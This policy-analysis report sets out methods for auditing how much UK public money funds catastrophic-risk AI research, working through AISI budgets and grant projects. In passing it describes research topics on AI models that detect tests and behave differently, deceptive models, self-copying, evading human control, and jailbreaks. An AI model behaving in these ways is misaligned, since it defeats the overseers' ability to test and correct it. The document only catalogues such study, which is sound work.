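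An audit can use two coders who don't confer. Each coder gives every project a category, marks the choice as clear or doubtful, and copies out the sentence the choice was based on. It helps if the coders don't know how much each project cost or what the other one chose. It may also help to pair someone who worries about AI catastrophe with someone who doesn't, because they are likely to misread abstracts in opposite directions.

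**Measure how often they agree.** Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of projects on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 grants and decide only whether each one is catastrophic-risk work.

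| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 85 of the 100 grants, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. By chance both would answer yes 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent of the time, and both would answer no 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 percent of the time, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Many researchers accept values above 0.6 and prefer values above 0.8, though these thresholds are only conventions.

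Kappa matters most when the category is rare, as catastrophic-risk work may well be in a general AI programme. Suppose the coders both say yes to two grants and no to 88, and each says yes to five that the other rejects. They agree on 90 percent of the grants, but kappa is only 0.23. Of the 12 grants that at least one coder accepted, both accepted only two. An auditor should publish the full table as well as kappa, so that readers can see where the coders disagree. GAO's account of its 2012 method doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed before they talked, so readers can't tell how much the finding of 43 doubtful projects depended on who read them.

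When coders disagree about a project, they discuss it, and a third person decides if they still can't agree. It is also sensible to ask the funder, as GAO did, because officials may have a fuller proposal. But officials have an interest in keeping the label, so the auditor should change a verdict only in response to a document, and should publish the verdicts from before and after the conversation.

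When there are too many projects to review, auditors can estimate where the money went by sampling pounds rather than projects, which financial auditors call monetary unit sampling. A random sample of projects would be as likely to include a £50,000 workshop as a £10 million research centre. To sample pounds from a £100 million programme, the auditor lists the grants with a running total, picks a random pound in the first million, and selects the grants that contain that pound and every millionth pound after it. This gives 100 selections, each representing £1 million. Any grant of £1 million or more is certain to be selected, and a £200,000 grant has a one in five chance. A £10 million centre is selected ten times but needs to be read only once.

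An auditor should report the relevant share as a range. Suppose 30 of the 100 selections are clearly catastrophic-risk work and 15 are doubtful, so the relevant share is 30 to 45 percent. Sampling error adds up to about nine or ten percentage points either way, so the true range could run from about 21 to 55 percent. The auditor should keep the two uncertainties separate, because reading more grants reduces the sampling error but not the doubt about how to classify grants.

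In GAO's 2012 figures, the agencies reported $91.4 million as risk research. Of that, $76.0 million clearly qualified and the other $15.5 million might have, so between 83 and 100 percent of the money qualified. GAO read every project, so this range has no sampling error.

### Relevant projects without the label

Auditors can make or uncover two kinds of classification error: counting a project that doesn't deserve the label, like NSF's water filters, and missing one that does. Precision is the share of counted projects that belong, and recall is the share of all relevant projects that were counted. By value, the precision of the 2006 nanotechnology figure was about 82 percent, but its recall is unknown.

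GAO did find some work missing from the national total. Between 2004 and 2007, the FDA used its operating funds for 15 projects on possible health risks of nanomaterials in products it regulates. One tested whether tiny particles of titanium dioxide in sunscreen pass through the skin. These projects would pass the primary-purpose test, but the FDA had no research budget and didn't usually track nanotechnology spending, so they were not counted. GAO told a Senate subcommittee in April 2008 that it could not work out how much such research cost because the agencies did not track it.

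NIST had a different complaint. It wanted GAO to show that NIST's research supporting work on risks was much larger than its research directly on risks. GAO was not wrong to leave out the supporting research, because that research had other main aims.

Keyword searches also miss relevant work. NIH searched more than 50,000 projects a year for set terms to build its list of risk research. GAO noticed that the search had missed a $35,044 part of a larger grant, because its abstract contained none of the terms. GAO came across this while reading the 58 projects NIH had reported, and it did not read the ones NIH had left out, so we can infer almost nothing from this one small omission about how many there were.

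Missed projects could matter a good deal for AI. A defence laboratory that studies whether AI helps people make pathogens might record the work as biosecurity, and a university mathematician who works on controlling advanced systems might hold a grant from a general mathematics programme. An audit that starts from a list of projects labelled "AI safety" can lower the government's figure but not raise it, even if the government spends more than it reports.

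Finding these projects is hard because they make up a small part of a large pool. Suppose a research council has £500 million of grants in neighbouring fields, and two of 100 selections from a sample weighted by grant size are catastrophic-risk work. The best estimate is £10 million, but the sample is consistent with anything from about £1 million to £35 million. A better approach is to search the pool with broad terms, read every result, and then sample the remainder to check what the search missed.

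### Language models as coders

Language models can do the broad search and perhaps some of the classification. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles, abstracts and subject terms of all 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025, more than two people could read in a reasonable time. They told it to flag a project only if AI had a substantive role, and it flagged 9,363, or 15.9 percent. The model then sorted the flagged projects into fixed categories, while the researchers reviewed the output and revised the rules for ambiguous cases.

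It is easier to tell whether a project uses AI than what it is mainly for, and a total based on flagged projects doesn't show how accurate the flags are. Small error rates also distort the results more when the kind of project being counted is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 grants fund work on catastrophic risk. A model that finds 17 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980 will flag about 37 grants, more than half of them incorrectly.

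If the auditor knows those error rates, they can correct the total. The model flagged 3.7 percent of the grants. Subtracting the 2 percent false-alarm rate leaves 1.7 percent, and dividing that by 0.83 (the 85 percent detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) gives about 2 percent, or 20 grants, but doesn't identify which ones. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022) proposed a more elaborate correction of this kind for foreign aid that donors had wrongly tagged as climate adaptation.

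*AI for Climate Finance* (Vaghefi, Hachcham and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of how accurately AI models can classify spending. The models read 25 project documents from a fund that pays for early warning of storms, floods and other disasters, and divided each project's budget between five purposes, such as forecasting and preparing people to respond. An answer counted as correct if it named the right purpose and the amount was off by no more than 5 percent of the project's total budget. A single plain instruction gave 41 percent accuracy. A system that broke the task into smaller questions, searched the document for each, and checked whether it had found enough evidence reached 87 percent, with 89 percent precision and 83 percent recall.

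The gap between 41 and 87 percent shows how much the score depends on how an auditor uses the model. Newer models would probably score higher on the same documents, but 25 documents is a small sample, and the five purposes are easier to tell apart than AI safety, AI security and general evaluation. Neither study tested whether a model can apply the primary-purpose test to AI grants.

An auditor can measure how closely a model's coding matches people's by treating the model as a third coder. The model and two people apply the same rulebook to a few hundred grants, and the people don't see the model's answers. The auditor then calculates kappa for each pair. If the model agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, it can reasonably code the remaining grants, with people reading the doubtful ones. Without that comparison, the auditor can use the model's output only to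 choose which grants people read.

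## What does the UK AI Security Institute's budget pay for?

An auditor can assess a grant scheme by reading its projects one by one, but AISI spends much of its money on its own researchers, whose work appears in no list of awards. The auditor therefore has to start from the institute's total budget and work down to what the researchers study. The total is also hard to establish, because DSIT, AISI's parent department, has revised it several times and leaves the institute's first 17 months out of its research tables.

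### From £100 million to £60 million a year

In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI that November. DSIT's research budgets don't divide this sum between financial years. Annual figures begin in April 2025, when DSIT (2025) published research and development (R&D) allocations that gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26.

Two months later the Treasury held a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI was to get £240 million out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for public computing and a unit to back British AI companies. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) spread the £240 million evenly over the four years from 2026–27. The sum is also part of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for those years, which is part of the government's £86 billion research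 budget. Adding these announcements together would count AISI's money several times.

| Financial year | Planned for AISI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | £100m, not split by year | Taskforce announcement, 2023 |
| 2025–26 | £66m, later £69.0m | DSIT allocations, April 2025; revised February 2026 |
| 2026–27 | £60m | DSIT plans, October 2025; repeated May 2026 |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60m a year | DSIT plans, October 2025 |
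| No period given | £120m extra | Treasury announcement, October 2026 |

The £69.0 million comes from a memorandum that DSIT (2026) published in February with its Supplementary Estimate. The £60 million is a fall of 13 percent (£9.0 million) from that figure and 9 percent from the original £66 million.

DSIT explained in a footnote that the £60 million reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations". DSIT (2026) repeated the figure in its May 2026 memorandum and described the reduction as "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The settlement explains the lower figure, but not how AISI could maintain its operations with less money. Perhaps 2025–26 included one-off purchases, or perhaps officials expected the institute to absorb the cut.

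The institute's budget stays flat, so if prices rise by 2 percent a year, its £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. The budget of every other organisation in DSIT's October 2025 table changes at least once over the four years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, goes from £220 million to £400 million.

AISI's own work is also getting more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which the institute argued that cheap tests can underestimate a model's abilities and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI will probably need a growing computing budget to test each new model as thoroughly as the last.

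In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI, without a start or end date. If AISI receives the money evenly over the four years to March 2030, its budget will average £90 million a year, 30 percent above the £69.0 million of 2025–26. If the money starts only in April 2027, the budget will be £60 million for 2026–27 and £100 million for each of the next three years. Either way, the 13 percent cut is likely to be short-lived, although it was still the plan when AISI's managers set their budgets for the current year.

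The extra £120 million was one item in a larger package, and the other items are easy to mistake for AISI funding. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, lists £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. It also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Including AISI's £120 million, these items total £479 million, so the institute gets a quarter.

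Some of this neighbouring money could pass the primary-purpose test. The £40 million unit has a good case because it deals with systems that have slipped their controls, which is what loss of control means, though it may spend most of its time on software agents that delete the wrong files. The biosecurity money is more doubtful. Its largest part, £100 million, pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This uses the technology to reduce a different danger, as the gas sensors did in GAO's nanotechnology audit. An audit of AISI alone will miss the £40 million unit, but widening it to everything that ministers called AI security will bring in a lot of ordinary cyber defence.

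### The year that DSIT's research table leaves out

Both of DSIT's 2026 memoranda give AISI's budget in a table of R&D spending that a parliamentary committee asked for. DSIT calls the table "contextual information" that "does not represent a firm spending commitment". Parliament votes on much larger totals, such as the £14,486.3 million for research and other investment in the February memorandum. AISI's £69.0 million is less than half of one percent of that. In its October 2025 plans, DSIT warned that it might move money between years and between programmes, so the figures are only a guide.

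The February table also compares each line with what DSIT spent in 2024–25. AISI's figure for that year is zero because, according to a note, it "was established at the start of 2025-26" and so had no R&D spending to record.

Ministers launched the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that in October 2024 the institute was working with its US counterpart and opening a grant scheme with an initial £4 million. The technology minister Feryal Clark cited the scheme that month in a written answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In February 2025 ministers made a formal statement about AISI to both Houses, and UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) contains the Lords version.

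In April 2025, DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment", which also suggests that AISI existed before then. In March 2026, a month after the memorandum, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that AISI was the world's first state-backed body of its kind, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI could not have been first if it had begun in April 2025, because the American institute already existed.

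Most likely, AISI got its own line in the research budget in April 2025, and an official then wrote "established" where "reported separately" would have been accurate. If so, its 2024–25 spending was recorded elsewhere. The year-on-year changes in all eleven lines, counting AISI as a rise of £69.0 million from zero, add up exactly to the £864.7 million change that DSIT reports for total R&D. AISI's 2024–25 spending is therefore either in one of the other ten lines or outside the R&D total.

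The best candidate among the ten is "Other DSIT programmes", which comes to £624.2 million for 2024–25. Some of the grant money may be under UK Research and Innovation, which helped run the scheme. Alternatively, DSIT may have treated AISI as an ordinary policy team before April 2025 and counted its salaries and contracts as running costs. If so, DSIT started to call the work research in 2025–26, although AISI had already been testing models and buying test suites.

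Under either explanation, this would be relabelling in the accounts, which makes the comparison between years misleading. The table appears to show British spending on AI security research rising from nothing to £69.0 million in a year. Suppose AISI spent £50 million in 2024–25 and DSIT recorded it under other programmes. AISI's spending then grew by £19 million instead of £69 million, and spending on the remaining programmes grew by about £80 million instead of the £29.8 million that DSIT reports.

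The budget documents give no figure for AISI's spending before April 2025, so any estimate has to come from plans. If the £100 million covered the two financial years from April 2023, spending averaged £50 million a year. If some of it was carried over into a third year, the average was £33 million. AISI was still hiring in 2024–25, so it probably did not spend more that year than the £66 million planned for the next. A reasonable estimate for 2024–25 is therefore £33 million to £66 million, though a parliamentary answer could provide the actual figure.

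### Whether AISI spent what it was given

In its 2025–26 accounts, published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) breaks its total outturn of £15,506.1 million into 12 areas, with figures going back to 2021–22. AISI isn't one of the areas in any year. The £240 million mentioned in the performance section is planned for future years.

AISI's budget is probably inside a line called "Digital, Broadcasting, Media and Broadband", which came to £288.0 million in 2024–25 and £243.3 million in 2025–26. DSIT's Estimates put spending on AI under a heading of almost the same name. That heading is also the only one DSIT links to its goal of "Technology You Can Trust", and the annual report describes AISI's work under that goal.

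The line fell by £44.7 million, although it is supposed to have gained a new £69.0 million institute. AISI's money may have been in the line in both years. But a £250 million research fund for mobile networks under the same heading ended in March 2025, which could explain the fall even if AISI's money was new. The accounts aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is correct.

DSIT explains the larger gaps between its budget and its spending. It attributes a £21.3 million underspend in its AI Group to a supercomputer project and doesn't mention AISI there, which is weak evidence that the institute spent roughly its full budget. A parliamentary question about AISI's line in the February memorandum could settle whether it did.

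AISI's spending may soon be harder to trace, including for auditors. The Burnham government decided in July 2026 to disband DSIT and merge its work into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to Computer Weekly. If the new department groups its spending differently, AISI's money will change headings for the second time in two years. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer, asked ministers to make sure AISI would not lose momentum during the move.

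### The summit and the supercomputers

The government spent £27.7 million on the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. That spending falls under events and administration in this report, because it paid for a venue, security, staging and logistics for a two-day meeting. There is a case for counting it as catastrophic-risk work, since the summit was about the risk from the most capable models. An international agreement may well be worth more than the research that £27.7 million would have bought, but counting the summit as research would mislead anyone trying to find out how much research there was.

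DSIT's research budgets don't show whether the summit's £27.7 million cost came out of the £100 million announced that year. If it did, only £72.3 million was left for the taskforce and the institute, and counting the full £100 million as research overstates it by 38 percent. If the summit had its own money, the government spent £127.7 million on the summit, taskforce and institute together. The summit cost almost half a year of AISI's present budget, which is a good reason to keep it in a separate row.

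Computing distorts the budget figures more. The government has said that AISI has priority access to £1.5 billion of computing, more than six times the £240 million that the institute was due to get over four years. Headlines that combine the two make AISI look like a billion-pound body. Priority access means that AISI's jobs go to the front of the queue on machines that universities and companies also use. The institute doesn't own the machines and can't redirect the money to anything else. Part of the cost is in the budget of UK Research and Innovation, whose total in DSIT's allocations for 2025–26 includes the AI Research Resource, the national pool of computers for AI research.

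The access still has a value, which an auditor could estimate from the hours AISI uses and a price per hour. The budget documents give neither. For example, if AISI used 5 percent of £1.5 billion of computing spread over five years, the access would be worth £15 million a year, a quarter of its £60 million budget. At 1 percent, it would be worth £3 million a year. AISI might use very little of the public pool if it buys time from commercial cloud companies to run tests next to a developer's own servers.

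### What the in-house money buys

By July 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If each technical employee costs £150,000 to £200,000 a year, including pension, employer's tax and office space, a hundred of them cost £15 million to £20 million, or 22 to 29 percent of the £69.0 million budget. Another hundred managers, policy officials and support staff at £90,000 each would bring staff costs to between £24 million and £29 million. That would leave more than half of the budget for computing, access to models, outside contractors and grants.

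The institute's outside work includes a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK for research on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Assuming grants take about £10 million a year, £59 million of the 2025–26 budget is left for in-house work and the contracts that support it.

Ministers have described the research in slightly different ways. In a letter to a committee chair about the institute's new name, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said AISI focuses on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That October, Baroness Lloyd listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In a question the following March, an MP assumed that AISI studies whether models could evade human control and how prone they are to misaligned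 actions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The table divides the in-house work into ten areas. DSIT publishes only a total, so the shares are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change.

| Area | Risk it studies | Assumed share of in-house money | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | A model helps someone make a weapon that could kill many people | 15% | Clearly |
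| Cyber misuse | A model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems for an attacker | 20% | Possibly |
| Safeguards | Users get round the refusals and filters meant to prevent misuse | 10% | Possibly |
| Alignment | A model pursues aims that its developers did not intend | 10% | Clearly |
| Control | A model with harmful aims does damage despite monitoring and restrictions | 5% | Clearly |
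| Autonomy | A model works unsupervised for long periods, acquires money or computing, or copies itself | 10% | Clearly |
| Human influence | Models manipulate people or make them dependent | 5% | Possibly |
| Societal resilience and criminal misuse | Wide use of AI disrupts services, or makes fraud and abuse easier | 10% | No |
| Shared tools and test methods | No single risk | 5% | Possibly |
| Management, policy and training | No research risk | 10% | No |

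Cyber misuse has the largest share because the public record mentions it most. It appears in both ministers' lists, the Rethink Priorities contract and the trends report that AISI published in 2025–26, which also covered chemistry and biology. Control has a small share because the field is new and its experiments are fairly cheap to run. The main item under shared tools is Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models, which researchers in other countries also use. Management includes activities other than research. For example, GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that training developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants.

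The four areas marked "clearly" add up to 40 percent, and those marked "possibly" add another 40. On these assumptions, the relevant share of AISI's £59 million in-house budget is between 40 and 80 percent, or £24 million to £47 million. Spreading the cost of management over the other areas raises the range to between 44 and 89 percent.

Changing the assumed shares moves the lower end of the range more than the upper end. If cyber work takes 35 percent of the money because its tests use so much computing, and everything else shrinks in proportion, the range becomes 33 to 84 percent. If AISI spends twice as much on alignment and control as the table assumes, the range is 51 to 84 percent. The share could fall below a third only if most of the work on weapons, alignment and autonomy were much smaller than everything published about AISI implies.

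Counting AISI's job notices over a year would give better evidence on staffing. The notices name the hiring team, so the count would show where the institute is growing, though it would understate the size of teams that rarely lose people. Publications can understate the cost of some work. A theoretical alignment paper may need two people and no computing, while a pre-release model test may need a large team and produce only a few paragraphs. Officials also have good reasons not to publish biology results in full.

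Cyber misuse accounts for half of the money whose classification is in doubt, so settling how to classify it would narrow the range most. AISI's cyber tests study the model as the attacker, which is a reason to count them as AI safety, but the scale of harm AISI has in mind is harder to establish. If contract specifications showed that three-quarters of the cyber work concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, the lower end of the range would rise from 40 to 55 percent.

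Safeguards research is similarly ambiguous. A method for getting past a model's refusals usually works on questions about both fraud and nerve agents, so the research is useful against either harm. The counterfactual test in the OECD's aid handbook helps here. Even if nobody feared mass harm, the government would probably pay for some safeguards work to protect children and fraud victims, but perhaps not for work as expensive as AISI's. Of the doubtful areas, human influence has the weakest case for inclusion. A model that can manipulate its overseers would be dangerous, but research on how chatbots affect lonely users has a different main aim.

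DSIT gives AISI one mission, to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Those risks include fraud and job losses as well as pandemics, and the mission doesn't rank them. Because there is one mission, the auditor could skip this sorting and treat the institute as a single project that passes the test, as the US occupational safety institute did with its nanotechnology research. But that verdict, like the EU's fixed climate markers, would stay the same if managers moved every alignment researcher to work on scams.

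The choice of categories matters most to people who worry mainly about loss of control. Alignment, control and autonomy together take 25 percent of the in-house money in the table, or about £15 million in 2025–26. For a philanthropist deciding whether government already covers this problem, that is a more relevant figure than AISI's £69.0 million or the £120 million in the latest announcement. The true amount spent on loss of control could easily be £10 million or £25 million, since it depends on spending shares that only AISI's managers know.

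The extra £120 million may lower the share of spending that goes to catastrophic-risk work. HM Treasury said in October that the money will pay for testing and research, but also for "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". Standards work usually does not meet the test for catastrophic-risk work. If a third of the extra money went on standards and the rest followed the present pattern, 27 to 53 percent of the £120 million would count as catastrophic-risk work, compared with 40 to 80 percent of the existing in-house budget.

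## What do UK grants for AI safety and responsible AI fund?

AISI also funds outside research, and an auditor can examine the individual projects. It has run three grant schemes. The Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how society copes with AI. The Challenge Fund offered £5 million for research on AI security. The Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropies, and its first round backed 60 projects on keeping advanced systems under human control. British public money also supports two related programmes that AISI doesn't run. The research councils finance Responsible AI UK, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI.

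### The Systemic Safety Grants

Ministers announced the grants, worth up to £8.5 million, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the money was for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyber attacks, but also on harnessing AI's benefits, such as higher productivity. The UK government's call, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), promised about 20 exploratory grants first and larger ones later.

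*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the UK AI Safety Institute's (AISI) list of answers for applicants, distinguishes research on model safety, which tries to make the models themselves less harmful, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities, from research on systemic safety, which tries to protect societies and their infrastructure as people use AI. AISI's own staff already worked on models, so the grants were meant to cover systemic safety, with a horizon of two to five years. An auditor should therefore expect only a small share of the grants to fund model safety, which wouldn't show that AISI had misused the money.

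More than 300 teams applied. The research councils' external reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those. AISI made the final choice, so the mix of projects is decent evidence of what it wanted from the scheme.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists each winning project's title, leaders and organisations, and groups the projects into seven themes, with a line or two on each theme. It doesn't include abstracts or grant amounts, so the table below is based on titles and themes, which are weaker evidence than the abstracts GAO's auditors read.

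| Project | Lead organisations | Category | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and certification for AI agents that operate a computer | Oxford | General model evaluation | Possibly |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | Fairness and social effects | No |
| An AI guide for investment strategies | Edinburgh | Adoption support | No |
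| Behaviour of AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Edinburgh | General model evaluation | Possibly |
| Ethically informed safety of AI in the public sector | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Adoption support | No |
| Workforce skills for safe cyber-physical systems | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Adoption support | No |
| Investigating and learning from AI safety incidents | Nottingham | Standards and measurement | No |
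| Resilience and accountability in "AI navigation" | East Anglia, Sussex | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Workplace skills to counter systemic risks | Queen Mary | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Integration and oversight of language models in clinics | Newtons Tree | Adoption support | No |
| AI agents in judicial decisions | Ulster | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Confidential and certified running of AI models | Imperial College London | Ordinary cybersecurity | No |
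| Safe AI in high-hazard environments | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Standards and measurement | No |
| Privacy and other risks of AI in smart wearables | Glasgow, Edinburgh | Fairness and social effects | No |
| AI agents that check whether information is true | Oxford, McGill, Mila | Fairness and social effects | No |
| AI and hard choices | Oxford | Loss of control and alignment | Possibly |
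| Synthetic data in the development of autonomous vehicles | Coventry | General model evaluation | No |
| Models that work out where a photo was taken | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Strategy and cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Leeds | General model evaluation | Possibly |
| Cooperative behaviour of systems of generative agents | King's College London | General model evaluation | Possibly |

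Of the 20 projects, seven (35 percent) concern fairness and social effects, five (25 percent) general evaluation, four (20 percent) adoption support and two (10 percent) standards. One concerns ordinary cybersecurity and one concerns loss of control. None is mainly about catastrophic misuse.

None of the 20 clearly passes the primary-purpose test and five might, so the relevant share is 0 to 25 percent. The hard-choices project is the strongest candidate. Its co-leader, the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. AISI describes the theme as improving decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which puts the project in the alignment row. But the description doesn't mention mass harm, and a machine that recognises a hard choice and passes it to a person would already be useful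 in a hospital.

Three of the other doubtful projects study groups of AI agents. AISI wanted to know whether competition or collusion could emerge among them "without designer intent", which is very close to the definition of loss of control. But competition authorities also worry about this, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high, and they might well have funded such a study without any fear of catastrophe. The last doubtful project concerns agents that operate a computer. Such an agent could copy itself elsewhere or merely delete somebody's files, and certification would help with both.

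Some projects marked "no" were harder to classify. The project on high-hazard sites seems to be about ordinary industrial safety, with AI incidentally involved, although an accident at a chemical plant can kill many people. Imperial's project looks more like ordinary security. It could protect a model's weights from theft, which may count as catastrophic-risk work, but AISI's summary of the theme also mentions confidentiality in private data exchanges. Moving the project to "possibly" would raise the upper end to 30 percent. The East Anglia project's title is too vague to classify it confidently, so "fairness and social effects" is a guess based on the word "accountability".

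Two people classifying projects by these titles would probably often disagree about whether one belongs under adoption support or social effects. Those disagreements wouldn't change the relevant share, which depends only on the top two rows of categories.

Each grant was worth at most £200,000, so AISI committed no more than £4.0 million to the 20 projects, and no more than £1.0 million of that went to the five doubtful ones. Those five are 25 percent of the projects, but their share of the money could be higher or lower. It would be 40 percent if they each received £200,000 and the other 15 received £100,000 each, and 14 percent if the amounts were reversed. UKRI pays these awards to the lead organisations, so its Gateway to Research database is the obvious source for amounts and abstracts. Reading the 20 abstracts would probably settle most of the doubtful cases.

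### The other £4.5 million

Twenty grants of up to £200,000 each account for at most £4.0 million of the £8.5 million. AISI planned to spend the rest on larger projects in a second phase, but did not give applicants a sum or a date. It said results from the first phase would help it choose those projects.

The first projects were due to run for 12 months and were already under way in the first half of 2025, so AISI could hardly have picked their successors before the spring of 2026. The scheme's published documents don't make clear whether AISI has awarded the £4.5 million since then.

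AISI may have spent the £4.5 million under another scheme's name. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encourages unsuccessful applicants to the first phase to try the Alignment Project. That is weak evidence that AISI funds its schemes one after another from a single grants budget. If the £4.5 million did move into a later scheme, adding up the three announced totals counts it twice. For now, an auditor should record £4.0 million as the most AISI can have awarded in the first phase and £4.5 million as announced only, though an MP could ask the minister what became of it.

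### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 each. The government promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks of the fund's opening, but applications stayed open until 1 August.

Unlike the Systemic Safety Grants, this fund has no list of winners to code. DSIT's two notices for it, both last edited on 27 October 2025, still describe it as a closed opportunity. On Contracts Finder, that status means the department may be considering applicants or may have had no suitable offers. The notices give 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, which must be a placeholder. AISI may have named the recipients elsewhere, but these records don't show that the fund paid anyone.

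An auditor can still classify the research the fund asked for. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* mentions four challenges but does not list them. The areas that officials and AISI's chair describe in it are protection against misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, alignment, and the resilience of society and critical infrastructure. Oversight and alignment clearly count as catastrophic-risk work. Whether protection against misuse counts is doubtful, for the same reason as with AISI's in-house safeguards research. Resilience work mostly does not count, if the Systemic Safety Grants are any guide.

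If the £5 million were split evenly between the four areas, the relevant share would be 50 to 75 percent, or £2.5 million to £3.75 million. If half went to misuse and the rest were split evenly between the other three areas, it would be 33 to 83 percent. Neither split is based on actual awards.

The press release also tied the fund to economic growth, and its headline mentioned public trust and wider use of AI. The fund still seems to be mainly for safety research rather than adoption, because researchers apply to the call and the terms in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* ask for work on unresolved safety and security questions that nobody would do without the funding. Ministers often justify safety research by its effect on growth, and an auditor who classified spending by that justification would have to count most of AISI as adoption support.

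### Coding the Alignment Project by sample

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It asked applicants to address one of two questions published in its *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The "loss of control and alignment" category covers almost exactly these questions.

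The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received applications from more than 800 teams in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and announced 60 awards in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's announcement describes three of the projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* summarises two more at Stanford, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen, describes its own. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, covers four in Canada. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute.

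| Project leader | What the project studies | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system designed to weigh evidence, show its reasoning and have few aims of its own | Clearly |
| Bergemann and Morris, Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives for aligning and controlling advanced AI | Clearly |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | A training method whose results researchers can predict | Possibly |
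| Van Roy, Stanford | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk | Clearly |
| Duchi, Stanford | The data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Possibly |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, ELLIS Institute | Models that notice a test and behave differently during it | Clearly |
| Jin, Toronto | Guarantees from game theory that groups of agents stay under control | Clearly |
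| Kong, Alberta | Whether corrective training can fix deceptive models after release | Clearly |
| Kahn, Toronto | How AI learns, using simulated physics data with known answers | Possibly |
| Jiang, Alberta | Estimating failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch | Possibly |

Six of the ten clearly pass the test and the other four might, so the relevant share of this sample is 60 to 100 percent. The ELLIS project, for example, clearly passes. If a model can detect when it is being tested, it may behave well until release, and no safety test can then be trusted. The team will deliberately build models with this ability, measure how well they detect tests, and look for ways to reduce the ability.

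Jiang's project is harder to classify. It concerns failures so rare that a tester could run a model for months without seeing one. Brooks gives the examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), evasion of policies and subtle safety violations. Statisticians in other fields already have methods for estimating the chance of such rare events, and an insurer would want the same estimates for a customer-service bot. Kahn's work is less closely tied to any particular harm. It creates data from simulated high-energy physics, where researchers know the true answer, to find out whether models learn the real structure behind the data or something cruder.

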